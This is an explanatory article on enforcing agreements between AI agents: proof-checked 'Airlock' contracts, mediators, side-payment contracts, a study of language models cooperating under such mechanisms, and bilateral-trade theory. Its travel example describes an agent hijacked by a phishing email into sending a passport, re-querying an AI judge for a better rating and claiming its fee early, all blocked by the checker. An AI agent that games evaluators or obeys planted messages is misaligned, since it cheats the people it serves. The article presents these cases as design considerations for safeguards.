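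Once a contract is live, fixing it may be impossible. The 388 contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection that did not use proxies could not be changed, so their owners could not have patched them even if they had found the flaw first. An upgradeable contract can be repaired, but anyone with the power to repair it could also steal the funds it holds. The 14-day delay that protects agents from a dishonest administrator would also give an attacker 14 days to exploit a flaw before an honest administrator could fix it.

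### Actions that need a proof

Smart contracts cannot control what an agent does outside the blockchain, such as sending a document or booking a room. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a different kind of commitment for such actions. The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through tools that the contract lists. Before each use of a tool, it must supply a formal proof that the action will comply with the agreed clauses. The untrusted agent does the hard part, finding the proof, and a small program checks it. If the check fails, the Airlock blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent.

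In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The Airlock holds the family's passport and 300 euros in escrow, which is the agency's fee. Three clauses apply at every moment:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros to the trip, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel booked must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

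An "expert", here an AI model with a prompt that both sides fix in advance, rates the hotels from photos and reviews. The agency receives the 300 euros once its agent proves that all three nights are confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass without this proof, the family gets the 300 euros back.

The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating and gets 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock records the first verdict and reuses it for the same evidence. This prevents an agent from running an AI judge many times and submitting only the favourable results.

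The agent then finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for up to 900 euros. It has to prove that the rating is high enough and that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000. That leaves 1,100 for the other two nights, which the agent can split as it likes. An ordinary permission system might need a limit for each payment, but here the agent only has to prove that each step keeps the total within budget.

Next, someone posing as the visa office emails the agent to ask for the passport. The agent believes the email and tries to send the document, but the Airlock blocks the action because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack. The agent also tries to collect its fee while the visa is still pending, and fails. When the visa arrives and all the nights are booked, the agent proves both facts and the Airlock releases the 300 euros, which the family can't withhold.

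The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. Let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in state s, where a state is a record of everything relevant to the contract, such as spending, bookings and messages. Let D(s, s′) mean that the requested action could lead from s to s′. For every s that fits what the agent can observe, and every s′, the agent has to prove:

C(s) and D(s, s′) ⟹ C(s′)

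The states s′ include those that occur during the action, so a payment can't exceed the budget even temporarily. The agent also has to prove that D allows at least one result, because otherwise an action that the description does not cover would pass automatically. Prices and bookings can change while the agent writes its proof, so the proof has to cover those possible changes.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove four guarantees, which hold for any agent, even a malicious or hijacked one:

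- The clauses hold in the real world from the start of the contract until it closes.
- The Airlock starts the payment only if the job is complete at that moment.
- The Airlock ends the contract early only for an agreed reason.
- If the contract has a deadline, either payment or termination begins by then.

None of these ensures that the agent will do the job. If it did nothing for 30 days, the family would get its 300 euros back but have no trip. They also don't ensure that a bank will complete a transfer the Airlock has started.

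The parties no longer have to trust the agent or each other, but the guarantees depend on seven assumptions about everything else.

| What the parties must trust | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a booking that takes the total to 2,300 euros |
| The tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do | The booking tool retries after a timeout and commits 900 euros twice |
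| The Airlock's control program keeps the clauses between actions | It waits too long to start the refund |
| The Airlock runs the agreed code | The host breaks the hardware protection and alters the code |
| The records match the world | The hotel charges more than the recorded maximum |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The clauses leave out something the family cares about |
| The agent has no other way to act | It emails the hotel directly and cancels a room |

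The developer of a payment tool can prove once that the tool records every instruction before sending it, and many contracts can then rely on that proof. Whether the clauses are right depends on the individual deal, and they can easily go wrong. No clause in the travel contract forbids the agent from committing money to a hotel before the visa decision, and in the example it commits up to 900 euros. If the consulate had refused the visa, the family would have recovered its 300 euros but might still have owed the hotel 900.

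The parties also have to accept the expert's verdict as the truth. If the dataset trade used this system, the seller would have to prove that the expert had approved the labels, not that the labels were right. The expert could make any of the mistakes that AI judges make, and a proof based on a wrong verdict would pass the checker. For such a job, the Airlock would add little to a smart contract with a fixed evaluator. The Airlock is more useful for jobs that involve passports, emails or bookings, which a blockchain cannot control.

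An Airlock could also make threats easier to carry out. Ciliberto and colleagues intend people to be able to bind their own agents with one, so a seller could put its agent in an Airlock under a clause that forbids sending the right file unless the buyer has bound itself to complain. The seller would no longer need to stake 500 to make the threat believable. A buyer could protect itself the same way, by binding its own agent never to make a false complaint or pay more than the agreed price, but only if it did so before the seller made its threat.

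## Mediators that act for the agents, and contracts that move payoffs

An agent that commits itself first can use its commitment as a threat. Commitments that either agent can refuse are safer for both, and game theorists have studied two kinds. In the first, a mediator chooses actions for every agent that joins. In the second, the agents choose their own actions but sign a contract that transfers money between them depending on what each does.

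### Handing over the move

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz defined a mediator as a reliable party that makes moves for the players who ask it to. The mediator follows a rule that everyone can read in advance, which gives the actions it will take for each group of players that might delegate. Players who don't delegate make their own moves, and the mediator has no power over them.

Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that one. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use, the game becomes:

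| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates or defects, delegating pays the same as defecting (3 or 1, respectively). If the other player delegates, delegating pays 2 and defecting pays 1. Delegating also pays more than cooperating directly whatever the other player does, so it is a dominant strategy. A player that delegates takes no risk, because the mediator cooperates for it only if the other player has also delegated.

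Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the other player is certain to defect, delegating and defecting both give a payoff of 1, so neither player gains by switching alone. But this equilibrium is fragile, because delegating is better if a player thinks there is any chance that the other will delegate. If the player puts that chance at p and expects the other to defect otherwise, delegating gives an average payoff of 1 + p, while defecting gives 1.

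Delegating to a mediator is not a dominant strategy in every game. In the investment game from *CoopEval*, the first player can do worse by delegating when the partner does not. If the mediator refuses to invest for a lone delegator, the first player would get 6 against a partner that shares the returns, compared with 10 from investing directly. If the mediator does invest, the first player would get 0 against a partner that keeps everything, compared with 4 from not investing. Both players delegating can still be an equilibrium, but each has to expect the other to delegate.

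A mediator must also be able to carry out the moves it takes over. In the dataset trade, it could hold the buyer's money and a finished file and swap them once both sides had delegated. If the seller had not cleaned the data yet, the mediator would have to run the seller's agent to clean it. Otherwise, it could only move the seller's money, and someone would still have to judge the work.

### Why advice is not enough

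A weaker kind of mediator only recommends moves, and each player decides whether to follow them. If no player gains by ignoring the mediator's recommendation, the result is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

Such advice can keep agents from competing for the same resource. Tennenholtz describes two agents that each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone at the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone at the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half that provider's payoff. A mediator could toss a coin to decide which agent to send to which provider. The agent sent to the slow one follows the advice because it gets 4 there and would get only 3 by joining the other agent. Each agent gets 5 on average. Without the mediator, each would average 3.6 in the equilibrium where both choose at random with the same odds.

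In the prisoner's dilemma, a player advised to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does, so it ignores the advice. Ordinary conversation before the game fails for the same reason.

A third party with money can promise payments as well as give advice. In the example with two providers, it could promise the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is then the dominant choice for the first agent and the slow one for the second. They choose different providers, so the third party never has to pay. Tennenholtz reports that promises can secure an outcome for free only if it was already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the third party would have to pay each player at least 1 for cooperating. That costs at least 2 in total, which is as much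 as the players together gain by cooperating instead of defecting.

### Groups that leave together

In an ordinary equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its move alone, but several agents might gain by leaving a mediator together. In a strong equilibrium, no group can change its moves to benefit every member. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium because both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. Mutual delegation is a strong equilibrium because no combination of moves gives both players more than 2. A strong equilibrium of a game with a mediator is called a strong mediated equilibrium.

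Tennenholtz also reports a result for larger symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. If the number of players is divisible by k! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × k), some mediator can make the highest total payoff stable against every group of up to k players. With six agents, this covers groups of up to three, and with 120 agents, groups of up to five. If the number is not divisible by k!, such a mediator may not exist. Buyers and sellers have different moves and payoffs, so the result does not cover most trades. It better fits agents that compete for the same servers or network routes. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found a natural class of mediators for routing that can secure fair and efficient outcomes against deviations by groups.

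### When some agents stay out

When there are many agents, it matters what the mediator does if only some of them delegate to it. It could defect on behalf of those that do, but then one agent that crashes or refuses would end cooperation for the rest. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) argues that mediators that punish this way probably won't work in practice. In its example, one diner refuses to let a booking platform choose a restaurant. The platform responds by sending all its other customers to the restaurant that diner picked, so everyone has a worse evening.

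Another proposal is a "Pareto mediator". Each agent submits the move it would make on its own and states whether it delegates. The mediator looks for better moves for the delegating agents, but it may not leave any of them worse off than the submitted moves would have. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that submit "defect" and delegate each get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because no other outcome gives the defector its payoff of 3.

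In a game with two players, delegating to a Pareto mediator never leaves an agent worse off, but with more players an agent can sometimes do better by not delegating. McAleer and colleagues simulated simple learning agents in randomly generated games. The punishing mediator did as well as the Pareto mediator with two players and two moves, but it did worse as they added players or moves. In games with many moves, few agents delegated to the punishing mediator.

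A Pareto mediator needs accurate figures for what each outcome is worth to each agent. When the figures were wrong, the agents stopped delegating to the mediator, and payoffs fell back to about the level without one. This failure is fairly safe, but it means the mediator does little for agents when it lacks accurate figures for them.

### Contracts that make cheating unprofitable

A contract can change the agents' payoffs while leaving them free to choose their moves. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay the cooperator an amount t. Economists call this a side payment. It moves money from one player to the other without creating any.

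The defector now gets 3 − t and the cooperator gets t. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 2 > 3 − t. Against a defector, it is better if t > 1. Both conditions hold whenever t is above 1. With t = 2, the game becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Once both have signed, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, whereas it remains one under a mediator. If both cooperate, neither pays anything. The agents can still fail to cooperate, because the contract has no effect unless both sign. It is therefore also an equilibrium of the whole process for both to refuse to sign and then defect.

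In the dataset trade, such a contract would have to fine a buyer more than 100 for not paying and a seller more than 60 for not delivering. Like any stake, these penalties need deposits and a reliable report of what each side did. A mediator that makes the moves itself doesn't need such a report.

Contracts can also enable deals that a mediator cannot. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which one player gets 1 by doing nothing and 0 by helping another player, who would gain 10 from the help. No outcome gives the helper more than 1, so a mediator cannot offer it anything better than doing nothing. If the other player promises by contract to transfer 5 in return for help, both end up with 5.

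### Why both sides have to sign

A promise from one side is enough in that example because only one player needs a reason to change its move. In 2005, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that promises made separately by each player do not secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The reason is easiest to see if defecting against a cooperator pays 3.5 instead of 3. Suppose each player has separately promised to pay 2 if it defects against a cooperator. Both then cooperate and get 2. But one of them could promise only 1.1. The other player would still cooperate, because cooperating against a defector would pay 1.1 and defecting would pay 1. The player that cut its promise could then defect and keep 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4. Each player can gain by undercutting in this way, so the two promises of 2 are not an equilibrium. (With the original 3, the lower promise would leave the defector with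 1.9, so it would have no reason to cut it. The problem arises only when the temptation to defect is larger.)

A joint contract takes effect only if both players sign the same terms. A player can no longer reduce its own promised payment while relying on the other's, because changing either payment requires a new contract, which the other player can reject.

A contract that both players accept can still divide the gains unfairly. If only one player can make proposals, it could demand a payment for agreeing to cooperate. The other player gets 1 without a contract, so it should accept any contract that gives it slightly more, and the proposer could keep almost 3 of the 4 available. Tewolde and colleagues report a similar trade-off in work by Andreas Haupt and colleagues (2024), where some forms of contract ruled out wasteful outcomes but could divide the gains unequally.

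### Training mediators by trial and error

Researchers tried these ideas on small neural networks that learn from rewards before testing them on language models. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mediator alongside the agents. Each agent learned to maximise its own payoff and had one extra move, delegating to the mediator. The mediator's reward was the total payoff of the agents that delegated to it.

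In the prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1 percent of the time. When they had a mediator, they delegated to it about 96 percent of the time. The mediator learned on its own the rule that Tennenholtz describes. It cooperated about 98 percent of the time when both agents delegated and about 1 percent of the time when only one did.

In a three-agent public goods game, a mediator that only maximised the total payoff of the agents that delegated to it encouraged free-riding. Each agent could keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which was doubled and shared equally among all three. If all contributed, each gained 1. If two delegated and the mediator contributed for them, those two each gained 1/3, while the third gained 4/3 without contributing. An agent therefore did best when it stayed out and the other two delegated.

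Ivanov and colleagues fixed this with two constraints. An agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out must not do better than it would by joining. When two agents delegate in this game, the best mediator that meets these constraints contributes for them only 75 percent of the time. That lowers the outsider's average gain from 4/3 to 1, which is what it would get by joining. The trained mediator came close, contributing 77 percent of the time.

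On a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone does, the simple mediator scored 0.65 with three agents and the constrained one 0.89. With 10 and 25 agents, the simple mediator's score fell below 0.02, while the constrained one scored 0.83 and 0.82.

A mediator that maximizes the total payoff can also deter an agent from delegating if that agent would lose out. In another game, two agents could cooperate and get 2 each, or one could accept nothing so that the other got 5. The simple mediator chose the second outcome because its total was 5 rather than 4, and the agent that stood to get nothing almost never delegated. The constrained mediator mixed the two outcomes, choosing cooperation about 60 percent of the time. The disadvantaged agent then got slightly more than the 1 it would have got from mutual defection, and delegated 98 percent of the time.

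Longer delegations worked better. In a public goods game with ten turns and three agents, the constrained mediator scored 0.48 when agents could leave after every turn and 0.99 when they delegated for the whole game. Agents that delegate for all ten turns only have to gain overall, rather than on every turn. Similarly, two companies' agents might delegate a month of small trades to a mediator even if some of those trades would lose money for one side.

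In 2023, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell tested contracts with similar learning agents, one of which could pay the others. According to Ivanov and colleagues, the three researchers fixed in advance what the payments would depend on, and the agents learned only how much to pay. Agents that trade in the real world would have to work out both the conditions and the amounts.

### Language models design their own rules

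Language models can read a new set of rules and propose changes to it, so Tewolde and colleagues were able to compare several mechanisms using the same agents. Their study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. Every model played every other in four games, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as "A0".

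Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game. The third was a three-player public goods game, in which contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and then shared out. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Both would do well at 5, but each gains by undercutting the other until they reach 2.

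The models played these games with no mechanism and with four kinds of help:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see their new partner's recent record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** each player proposes a mediator, and all of them vote on which proposals they approve. The most popular one enters the game, and each player decides whether to delegate to it.
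- **Contracts:** each player proposes payments for each move, and the players vote in the same way. The winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms except the simpler reputation system can support full cooperation as an equilibrium in which no player relies on an empty threat. The simpler system can support it in a weaker sense. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. Because cooperation was possible in theory under every mechanism, differences between the scores mostly reflect how the models behaved.

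The table rescales payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep moving to whichever models earn the most.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Investment game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
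| Reputation, longer records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation and contracts scored about the same in three of the four games. Contracts had a higher average mostly because of the public goods game, where they scored 0.88 and mediation scored 0.47. The averages are therefore weak evidence that contracts are better for trades between two agents.

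With no mechanism, selection removed the few models that still cooperated, and payoffs fell. With mediation or contracts, it instead removed the models that handled the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost complete. After selection, repeated play did nearly as well without a third party, though it works only if the same agents keep meeting.

Reputation did worst. Longer records lowered scores in every game, although in theory they should help, because they let a player distinguish a partner that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat. Under both versions, the models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. The models seem to have had trouble using the information, so marketplace operators should not assume that publishing more of each agent's history will make agents more cooperative.

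### Good proposals and poor ones

Many of the mediators the models proposed would have worked. In the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game, 80 to 89 percent of them made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, mostly because of designs by GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2.

One sample prompt includes a mediator that cooperates for its members whether one player delegates or both do. Delegating to it is the same as cooperating, so each player gains by staying out and defecting. To avoid this, the mediator's rule has to protect a player who delegates alone.

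Contract proposals made cooperation a dominant strategy 94 percent of the time in the public goods game and 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the investment game, which was harder, Claude's contracts succeeded 83 percent of the time and the other models' only 50 to 67 percent. The two players have different temptations, but the contracts could set only one payment per move, the same for both players. Buyers and sellers also have different temptations, so a contract between them should set a separate penalty for each.

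The group could do well even if some proposals were bad. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the investment game. Players signed the winning contract at even higher rates. After signing, they only had to recognize that cooperating would give them a higher payoff.

Under mediation, each agent still had to choose to delegate, and the two weakest models often did not. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and Qwen 0.58, while the other four scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Randomising can help in a game like poker, but here it only reduced GPT-4o's payoff. A weak agent on either side can therefore make mediation fail, because the mediator cooperates only if both players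 delegate.

Contracts carry a different risk, because an agent can sign one that leaves it worse off. The Gemini model without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In public goods, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A principal whose agent can sign contracts would do well to check them for terms that are worse than no deal.

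A contract can also add complexity where agents only need to coordinate. Tewolde and colleagues ran a fifth game, the stag hunt, in which both players do best by choosing the same risky option and neither gains by switching if the other chooses it. With no mechanism, players averaged 3.7 points out of 5. Contracts raised this to 4.3, mediation to 4.7 and repetition to 4.8. The two weakest models averaged 3.5 each under contracts, about the same as without them. A simple recommendation might be enough for such a game.

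### The reasons agents gave

GPT-5.2 sorted the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification and could assign several to one decision. The analysis leaves out the Gemini model without reasoning because it gave no justifications. The most common justifications were maximising one's own payoff and finding an equilibrium. Models almost never mentioned beating the other player, reducing inequality or following social norms. They seem to have cooperated because they saw that it would increase their own payoff, which is what the mechanisms are meant to achieve.

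Under repetition and reputation, the models' reasoning often covered whether to trust the other player or how to influence it later. These topics rarely came up under mediation and contracts. With reputation, 58 percent of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about what the other player intended or would do.

This suggests that a good mechanism can make another agent's character less important, but the comparison is biased in favor of mediation and contracts. For those two, the analysis covers only the final move, after the players had chosen a mediator or signed a contract. It leaves out the earlier proposing and voting stages, when an agent would have most reason to think about what others would accept. Written reasoning also may not show what caused a decision.

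### What perfect enforcement leaves out

The models played under much easier conditions than traders face. Every game had two or three players and at most four basic moves, and everyone knew all the payoffs. Each match-up ran only three times, so the scores of individual models are less reliable than the averages. Newer models have superseded all six and would probably make fewer mistakes like GPT-4o's, but the study cannot show whether they would also be better at writing contracts that exploit weaker agents. The study also does not measure harm to anyone outside the game, such as customers of two sellers that use a mediator to keep prices high.

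Enforcement was also perfect, because the software recorded every move, collected every payment and was never bribed. In the dataset trade, a contract would depend on an evaluator that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the buyer has paid, and the seller has agreed to pay a penalty if the evaluator finds the labels bad. Running the crude script saves the seller 50. With a perfect evaluator, any penalty above 50 would deter the seller from running it. If the evaluator errs 20 percent of the time, the script raises the chance of a penalty from 20 to 80 percent, so the penalty has to exceed 50 / 0.6, or about 83. An honest seller would then lose about 17 on average to mistaken penalties, so it would have to charge more to make the same profit.

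## Confidential mediators and private information

In the games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, every player knew every payoff. In the dataset trade, the buyer hides its value of 180 and the seller hides its cost of 60, and their bluffs can prevent a deal, leaving nothing to enforce. If both told a mediator the truth in confidence, it could announce a price that suits both whenever one exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mediator can do this every time unless someone subsidises the trade or forces the agents to take part.

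### A mediator that bluffs for both sides

The proof starts from the revelation principle, which applies to any bargaining procedure, however many offers, counter-offers and bluffs it involves. For any equilibrium of such a procedure, a mediator can produce the same deal by asking each agent for its true figure, working out how that agent would have bluffed, and carrying out the deal that the bluffing would have produced. Neither agent gains by lying to this mediator, because a lie would only make the mediator bluff in a way that the agent could have chosen in the original procedure but had no reason to. A mediator that gets honest answers can therefore achieve anything that open bargaining can, so any limit on what such a mediator can achieve also applies to all bargaining.

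Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a procedure in which each agent names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Suppose each agent knows only that the other's cost or value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 200. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus 50, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus about 17. With a cost of 60 and a value of 180, the seller asks for 90, the buyer bids 137 and they trade at about 113. But if clean data were worth only 100 to the buyer, it would bid 83 and they would not trade, although a deal would have gained them 40 between them. A mediator that bluffed for them in the same way would lose the same deal.

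The principle requires a mediator that keeps to its rule after hearing both figures. A human mediator who heard 100 and 60 would be tempted to suggest 80 and save the deal, and agents that expected this would bluff to the mediator. A program can keep to the rule, but an ordinary smart contract would make both figures public, so the program would have to run somewhere private, such as a TEE.

### Why honesty costs money

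Xu, Zhang and Conitzer (2023), in *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups*, list the four properties that the theorem shows to be incompatible:

- **Honesty:** each side does best, on average, by reporting its true figure.
- **Voluntary participation:** each side, knowing its own figure, expects not to lose by taking part.
- **No subsidy:** the buyer pays at least as much as the seller receives.
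- **Efficiency:** the two trade exactly when the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

The theorem applies when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, their ranges overlap, and every figure within each range is possible. The result can fail without the last condition. For example, if the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others.

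A mediator can get both agents to report honestly by subsidising the trade. It charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Each agent's report affects whether it trades but not its own price, so both report honestly and every worthwhile trade happens. In the dataset trade, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 180. Each agent gains 120, but the trade creates only 120 in total, so the mediator has to cover the other 120.

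Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no cleverer rule avoids this. Any honest and efficient rule gives each side the same average gain, apart from a fixed entry fee. If both figures have the same range, the mediator cannot charge such a fee, because a buyer with the lowest possible value and a seller with the highest possible cost expect nothing from trading and would refuse to pay. The smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is

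∫ F(t) (1 − G(t)) dt

where F(t) is the chance that the seller's cost is at most t, 1 − G(t) is the chance that the buyer's value is above t, and the integral covers the overlap between their ranges.

### The case from 0 to 1

Suppose the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Trading whenever the value exceeds the cost would gain 1/6 on average, and the formula gives a subsidy of ∫ t(1 − t) dt, which is also 1/6.

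To find out how much trade a mediator can afford without a subsidy, call the value v, the cost c and the gap between them d. Letting that pair trade creates a gain of d. It also makes it more attractive for buyers with values above v to pose as this buyer, and for sellers with costs below c to pose as this seller. The mediator has to leave all of them better off to keep them honest, and economists call these payments information rents. Those buyers make up 1 − v of all buyers, and those sellers make up c of all sellers, so the trade costs 1 − v + c in rents, or 1 − d. Over all the trades that the mediator allows, the gains have to cover the rents:

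average d ≥ 1 − average d, so average d ≥ 1/2

If every worthwhile trade goes through, the average gap is only 1/3. The mediator therefore has to refuse the trades with the smallest gaps, which create the least value and cost the most in rents. If it refuses every trade with a gap below g, the average gap of the rest is g + (1 − g)/3, which reaches the required 1/2 when g is 1/4. The agents then trade with probability (3/4)²/2, or 9/32. Multiplying this by the average gap of 1/2 gives an expected gain of 9/64, which is 84 percent of the 1/6 they would gain if every worthwhile trade went through.

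Chatterjee and Samuelson's midpoint procedure also produces a trade exactly when the gap is at least 1/4 (50 on the scale from 0 to 200), so in this case no mediator can improve on two agents that play that equilibrium. Better enforcement would not help either, because the agents never agree to the lost deals.

A mediator that wants to make money refuses even more trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker maximises its profit by allowing a trade only if the gap is at least 1/2. In the dataset example, it would charge the buyer 160, pay the seller 80 and keep 80, leaving each agent a gain of 20.

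These results assume agents that have worked out the equilibrium. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, calculated what simpler traders would do in the midpoint procedure. A naive buyer, which thinks every asking price from 0 to 1 is equally likely, bids too low, and a naive seller asks too much. If each trader instead expects the other to be naive, both bluff less than in equilibrium.

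| Who decides | Smallest gap that leads to a trade | Chance of trade | Total gain | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator with a subsidy of 1/6 | 0 | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
| Two traders that each expect a naive partner | 1/6 | 35% | 0.154 | 93% |
| Best mediator without a subsidy | 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
| Two naive traders | 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083 | 50% |
| Profit-seeking broker | 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083, half of it the broker's | 50% |

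The best mediator would therefore greatly help the naive pair, since honest reporting is also their best choice under its rule. It would slightly hurt the pair in the second row, whose mistaken beliefs happen to save some deals.

Other distributions can be worse than the uniform one. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best mediator without a subsidy always secures at least half of the full gain, and that in some cases it can secure barely more than half. Before their proof, the worst case was known only to lie between 32 and 74 percent. The guarantee holds for a mediator that knows how likely each value and cost is. A marketplace could estimate these probabilities from past trades in a common service, but nobody would know them for a new kind of work.

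### Paying for the subsidy in advance

Agents could fund the subsidy themselves if they joined a marketplace before learning their own figures. In the uniform case, each side then expects to gain 1/6 under the subsidised rule. The marketplace could charge each of them 1/12 per possible deal, which covers the subsidy and leaves each with an expected gain of 1/12. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient rules that need no outside money, but some traders expect to lose under these rules once they know their own figures. A seller that discovers its cost is 0.9 would rather leave than pay the marketplace's fee. Membership therefore has to be binding, like the longer delegations that worked best in Ivanov and colleagues' experiments.

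Anonymous agents would also exploit the subsidy. One operator could run both the buyer and the seller of a worthless file, report a value of 1 as the buyer and a cost of 0 as the seller, then pay nothing and collect 1. A marketplace would have to know who operates each agent before it offered such a rule.

Xu and colleagues found an exception for large groups. In their example, one sports club buys the use of a field from another, and each club's members share the cost or the income. If the buyers value the field more on average than the sellers, a vote at a preset price approaches full efficiency as the clubs grow. Because the result depends on large groups, it is of little use when only two agents bargain.

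### Keeping a weak side's secret

A mediator can also help by withholding information. In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani studied disputes between countries, where no court can enforce a settlement. They found that a mediator who makes non-binding recommendations can do as well as an arbitrator who can impose a decision. The mediator helps because it can avoid telling a strong side that its opponent is weak. Hörner and colleagues argue that simple forms of direct communication can't match this because they don't allow confidentiality.

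The same idea works for a dispute over 100 held in escrow. Suppose each agent's evidence is strong with 60 percent probability and weak otherwise, and only that agent knows which. Arbitration costs 20 in fees. After fees, an agent with strong evidence expects 70 against one with weak evidence, which expects 10. If both have strong evidence or both have weak evidence, each expects 40. The mediator asks both agents about their evidence, then either proposes a split, which each may refuse, or sends them to arbitration.

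A strong agent that knows its opponent is weak will refuse anything below 70, which tempts weak agents to claim to be strong. The mediator can deter them by sending the arbiter some of the disputes in which both agents claim to be strong. A bluffer who faces a strong opponent there gets only 10. The table compares a mediator that tells each side what the other reported with one that keeps the reports secret. In both cases, the mediator sends the arbiter just enough disputes to deter weak agents from bluffing.

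| Evidence | Share of disputes | Mediator passes on the reports | Mediator keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 36% | Arbiter in 5/6 of cases, otherwise 50–50 | Arbiter in 5/9 of cases, otherwise 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 48% | 70–30 | 50–50 in 1/3 of cases, otherwise 70–30 |
| Both weak | 16% | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| **All disputes that reach the arbiter** | | **30%** | **20%** |

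With the secretive mediator, a strong agent offered 50 does not know whether its opponent is strong or weak. The opponent is weak in one third of such cases, so the arbiter would award the strong agent 50 on average, and accepting the offer is just as good. An honest weak agent now sometimes gets 50 from a strong opponent instead of 30, and a bluffer sometimes gets 50 from a weak opponent instead of 70. Both changes make bluffing less tempting, so the mediator does not need to send as many pairs to the arbiter.

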